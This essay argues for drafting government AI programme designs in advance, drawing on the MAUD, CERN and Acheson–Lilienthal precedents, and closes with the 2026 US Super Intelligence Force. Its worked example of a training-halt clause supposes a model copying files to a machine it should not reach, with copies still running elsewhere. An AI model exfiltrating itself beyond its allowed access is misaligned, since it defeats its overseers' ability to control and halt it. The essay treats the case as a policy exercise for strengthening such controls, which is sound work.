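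Britain's MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, concluded in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, received the findings in Washington and locked them in his safe. Mark Oliphant, a physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States in August and discovered that Briggs's committee had not seen them, so he began to lobby American physicists himself. Vannevar Bush took the British conclusions to President Roosevelt on 9 October, and Roosevelt approved a much larger effort.

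The committee's cost estimate was far less useful than its physics. The committee expected a uranium separation plant to cost about £5 million, then worth $20 million. The Manhattan Project spent roughly $1.5 billion on plants for uranium and plutonium, although it built several kinds at once. An accurate figure might have discouraged Roosevelt, but a government that relied on the committee's estimate would soon have run out of money.

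CERN was planned without the pressure of an emergency. Konrad Seifert gives the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi most of the credit for preparing it, in an informal history that he calls a patchwork of inferences. After a trip to the United States in 1946, Amaldi's research group worked out what an accelerator would need and cost. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed that UNESCO, the United Nations' science and education agency, support regional laboratories. Amaldi and Pierre Auger, who directed UNESCO's science division, then travelled around Europe to persuade governments and scientists. Niels Bohr, who had his own plans in Copenhagen, doubted that research on this scale was feasible, and the British asked what else the money could buy.

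Eleven states agreed in February 1952 to set up a provisional council, with Amaldi as its secretary-general. The council drafted the convention, chose a site near Geneva and designed the machines before the permanent organisation existed. Its engineers first planned a proton accelerator of about 10 billion electronvolts. That August, some visited Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and learned of a new way to focus the beam. The council then switched to a machine more than twice as powerful. The member states did not have to renegotiate the 1953 convention, because it set only a minimum of 10 billion electronvolts for this accelerator.

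The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 was more detailed than most peacetime plans, and it failed. A board of five consultants under David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote it in about two months for Dean Acheson's State Department committee. They proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Nations could still do safer work, such as medical research. The consultants thought inspectors could not reliably police dangerous plants run by national governments, but if no nation was allowed such a plant, finding one would itself prove a violation.

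President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto and objected to the intrusive controls. It also wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, while Baruch's plan let the United States keep them until the controls were working. The UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. Stalin was already building a bomb, so probably no wording would have won him over.

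These four cases are a favourable sample, because historians remember the plans that reached a president or a vote. Many others must never have got that far. Even among the four, leaders used no plan exactly as written, so fallbacks and people who understand them are at least as important as the preferred text.

### A working method

No government has tried the following method on an AI programme, but each part is based on something that went wrong or right in those cases.

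Drafters should first divide the design into modules that a government can use separately. For example, a rule on halting training, a security standard for data centres and an annex on inspections could go into a law on private companies if the public programme never starts. Each module should begin by listing the assumptions it depends on, such as who owns the model weights.

Where a choice is political, the drafters should write alternative clauses instead of guessing the answer. For example, one clause could allocate votes by investment, another could give each state one vote, and a third could require both kinds of majority. Ten open questions with two answers each give 1,024 possible designs, which is too many to check. The team could test three or four consistent packages, such as a national programme, a coalition and an agreement between rivals, and note which clauses need to change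 together.

Lawyers from each likely member state would then sort the clauses into those that fit within existing powers, those that need a new statute, and those that might be unconstitutional. The team should draft any new statutes at this stage and show them to legislators, since the Treasury's three-page proposal caused much of the trouble in 2008. Cost estimates should include a date and unit prices so that others can update them. They should also give a range, because the MAUD report's estimate would have been less dangerous with a realistic upper limit.

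The design should also include steps for setting up the programme and for leaving it. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh complains that people jump between a Manhattan Project, a CERN and an Intelsat without explaining how a government would set one up, or how it would leave the arrangement once AGI existed. He adds that some measures take a long time to prepare while others can wait, so governments need to know which to start first. Marsh had worked closely with the AI Futures Project, and his post uses that group's method of tracing a policy through a detailed scenario to see whether it still helps several steps later.

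Officials who might hold the real jobs can test a draft by playing through a crisis against the clock, using only its text. Equipment needs physical trials as well. Marsh wants a "shovel-ready" plan to convert data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. Public money would pay for the technology, and installers would first try it on small data centres in the United States. The government could then require new data centres to be able to fit it quickly. A full conversion would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, trained in advance. Brundage wants regular attempts to break into a programme's chips and data centres, perhaps by the National Security Agency.

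An exercise is useful only if someone acts on its findings. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation of an influenza pandemic that began in China. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge and where the money would come from. The department's draft report recorded these problems in October, a few months before many of them recurred in the response to Covid.

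After the exercises, the drafters should give the text to reviewers whose job is to make it fail. One could play a rival state, another a company's lawyer, and a third a leader in the host country who wants sole control. They should be free to exploit any ambiguity, since real opponents would.

Someone also has to keep the design ready. A keeper inside government has access to classified information and ministers, but may leave with the administration. A university or institute lasts longer but depends on others for classified information. A small government office with an outside partner that holds a full unclassified copy would reduce both problems. Marsh suggests signing up outside experts in advance through the National Defense Executive Reserve, a provision of the Defense Production Act, so that the keeper could call on them.

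The keeper's review dates should depend on how quickly each part becomes outdated:

| Part of the design | How quickly it dates | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip numbers, prices and compute thresholds | Within months | Every quarter, and when a new generation of chips goes on sale |
| Sites, power and supply contracts | Within a year | Every six months |
| Legal powers | Unpredictably | After a relevant statute, court ruling or election |
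| Votes, halts and rules for leaving | Over several years | Every year, and after each exercise |

The keeper would brief ministers when an event on a separate list of triggers occurred. The list might include the theft of a frontier model's weights, a sudden loss of foreign access, good evidence that a developer had lost control of a model, and a rival's announcement of its own programme. A trigger should lead only to a meeting within a day or two, so that a false report could not launch the programme.

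### One clause, from draft to revision

The power to halt training is a good clause to try this on, because a government could use it in almost any design. A first draft might be two sentences long:

"The duty officer must halt a training run when a member of staff reports a danger. The run may resume when two thirds of the board agree."

The coalition version would add the founding governments' own graduated power to stop work.

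An American lawyer would ask what happens if the president orders the officer to continue. The clause could make that order void, but a court might not uphold a limit on the president's control of officials. Congress could strengthen the clause by forbidding the use of public money for work on a halted model. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not authorised can face criminal penalties, so the people who run the machines would have a personal reason to refuse the order. The lawyer would also want the operating company's contract to permit a halt and specify who pays for idle machines.

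Leicht's budget for chips and data centres implies a cost of $8 million an hour, so a three-day halt would lose computing time worth nearly $600 million. The programme could afford that, but its timetable should allow for halts, or every one will look like a failure to the people waiting for results.

Suppose the team runs an exercise in which a technician reports, at two o'clock on a Saturday morning, that a model has copied files to a machine it should not be able to reach. The table lists some problems the exercise might reveal, with a change to the text for each.

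| What goes wrong | Change to the clause |
|---|---|
| The officer stops the training run, but copies of the same model go on working as research assistants at another site | A halt covers every copy at every site |
| Three of the five board members answer the telephone. Two vote to resume, and they disagree with the third about whether that is two thirds | Resuming takes four votes, however many members take part |
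| A minister orders the officer to resume because a rival is catching up | Only the board may lift the halt; the officer records the order and sends it to the board |
| Engineers keep the machines running for 40 minutes while they save their work | They have five minutes to save one encrypted copy |
| The partner governments hear about it on Monday from a newspaper | The officer must tell them within an hour |

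The hostile reviewers would then attack the new version. They might call the work "evaluation" instead of training, or move the model to an intelligence agency that the board does not oversee. They might also file so many false reports that staff stopped taking reports seriously. The drafters could prevent the first two by making the halt cover every use of the model and by banning transfers while it is in force. To deal with false reports, they would need to add a quick way to restart work, which the first draft lacks.

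The revised clause could read:

1. Any member of staff may ask either of two duty officers to halt work on a model. The officer must do so at once.
2. The halt covers all training and use of the model, and of every copy, for any purpose. Staff have five minutes to save one encrypted copy.
3. The compliance team examines the report within an hour and may lift the halt if it finds no danger. Otherwise only the board may lift it, with at least four votes.
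4. During a halt nobody may transfer the model or spend public money on running it.
5. The officer tells every founding government about the halt within an hour.

This version still has weaknesses. The compliance team could lift every halt, so an auditor should check its decisions. The clause also has to specify whether models that share only some of their weights count as copies. A second exercise should test the new text at a different hour, with one of the officers working for the other side.

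The keeper should record why each sentence is in the design. Baruch could change the Acheson–Lilienthal plan partly because he had the authority to present it and its drafters did not. A note explaining that the fourth rule is meant to stop a president from ignoring the board would make the loss obvious to the other governments if a negotiator dropped the rule, though it would not prevent that.

### Objections to drafting early

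Parts of any design will be wrong by the time a government needs it. The Treasury's $500 billion became $700 billion within five months, and the Centre for Future Generations' chip count is already out of date. The parts that date fastest, such as prices and chip numbers, are the easiest to replace, while a good voting rule can last for decades. Leaders in a hurry might still use an old draft because it is available, so each module should carry an expiry date, after which the keeper has to renew or withdraw it.

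A ready plan might also make a race more likely, a worry Marsh takes seriously even though he favours preparation. He gives the example of a law that would let the US government consolidate the country's computing power to increase its lead over China. Without an agreement, such a law would leave the United States better off and China worse off. That might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also reduce American interest in a deal and increase both countries' fear of each other. Marsh is unsure which effect would be larger.

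This objection has no complete answer, because a detailed plan for a national crash programme would make one easier to start. But drafters can begin with halts, security standards and inspections, which are useful whether or not countries race. Marsh thinks that preparing to verify a deal has few drawbacks in any of the futures he considers, and that waiting makes verification harder, because China is building its own chip industry and there are more chips to trace every year. A government could publish these parts of its design and invite rivals to comment. If it also drafts a national programme, it should draft its offer to rivals at the same time.

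Drafters also tend to favour their own side. Forethought's design gives the United States 52% of the votes on the assumption that it would not join otherwise, but a drafter in Seoul or Berlin might have tested that assumption harder. CERN's origins suggest that self-interest need not ruin a plan. In Seifert's account, Rabi wanted the laboratory partly because it would bring West Germany back into European science and slow the spread of nuclear weapons on the continent, both of which suited the United States. European governments accepted the plan anyway because it gave them something they wanted. Seifert infers Rabi's motives from a small amount of research, so that part of the account is less certain.

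The Soviet government saw much less benefit for itself in Baruch's plan. A team from each likely member could therefore write its own version of the disputed clauses, and the drafters could publish these side by side. Marsh similarly warns that demanding ideological purity in hiring would lead to poor judgement.

The last objection is that other measures should come before a laboratory. Some critics of a CERN for AI think that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. They argue that a new public laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the companies and do little for safety. They say that merging the leading companies into one project during a pause might help, but they do not expect it to happen. They want governments to agree first on red lines, which are things no developer may do, and then to create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy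 Agency. They think work on a laboratory distracts from both.

The best precedents for agreeing on general terms first and settling the details later are the ozone treaties and the EU's AI Act. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states in general terms to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol added limits on particular chemicals two years later, and the parties have tightened them since. The EU passed its AI Act before every technical threshold had been defined, and its AI Office is filling in the rest. The nuclear case fits less well because the institution came before the main agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, eleven years before states began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

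The objection is persuasive against founding a laboratory first, especially if the purpose is safety, but much weaker against drafting. The EU could leave its thresholds for later because it already had a Commission to write them and courts to settle disputes. The United States and China share no such institutions. If they agreed on a red line tomorrow, someone would still have to write definitions, rights of entry, and provisions for inspectors and a budget before either country could trust the other.

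This argument is a good reason to draft the inspection module before the laboratory. But the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants doubted that inspectors could police dangerous work that remained under national control. The same doubt applies to AI, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. If inspections proved too weak, governments might still need the design for a joint programme.

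### The Super Intelligence Force

The US Super Intelligence Force is close to the opposite of a pre-drafted design, because the government created the body first and is working out the policy afterwards. President Trump announced the Force on 4 October 2026. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force's members adopted a charter at their first official meeting on 15 October. Their report to the president is due 120 days after that meeting, on about 12 February 2027.

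Official text on the Force's mandate is scarce. In his announcement, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Trump said the Force would aim to keep America ahead in "Super Intelligence" and protect Americans' interests. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces the Force to an executive order of 29 September. But the order's purpose and implementation sections, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, only tell agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, the White House released no official details of the Force's powers, and the fuller account comes from a copy of the charter that the *Wall Street Journal* and Politico reported on.

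On that account, the Force has to recommend policy rather than build anything. Financial Express adds that it will not be a research laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force's report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The Force may also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. None of these accounts gives it the task of designing a public AI programme.

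Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, with three vice chairs from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The members include the vice president and the defense secretary. The Force began by commissioning a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Gold reports that the study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The Force must also consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators. The study and consultations have to fit into the same four months as writing the report and getting the members to agree on it.

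The Force seems to be forming its views as it goes. Three days before the charter took effect, vice chair Scott Kupor said that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that their work was done, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check and enforce. He opposed a broad slowdown because other countries would carry on. By the day after its first meeting, the Force was telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

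Ready-made modules could help with several of these questions. A tested clause on incident reports would define an incident and specify who must report it, to whom and within how many hours. A draft on audits would cover how to choose auditors and what happens when a company refuses them entry. Without such texts, the Force will probably have to borrow existing rules. Clayton, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to that agency and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk. Their rules on disclosure and audits may suit companies' reports fairly well, but neither body has had to decide when to stop a training run.

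The other difficulty is that Congress would have to pass any legal duty to report incidents. Several influential Republican senators did not know about the plan before Trump announced it, according to Politico's reporting in UA.News. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. The Treasury had the same problem in September 2008, when legislators had barely seen its plan. The Force could avoid this by giving the relevant committees draft clauses, with alternatives, before its report is due in February.
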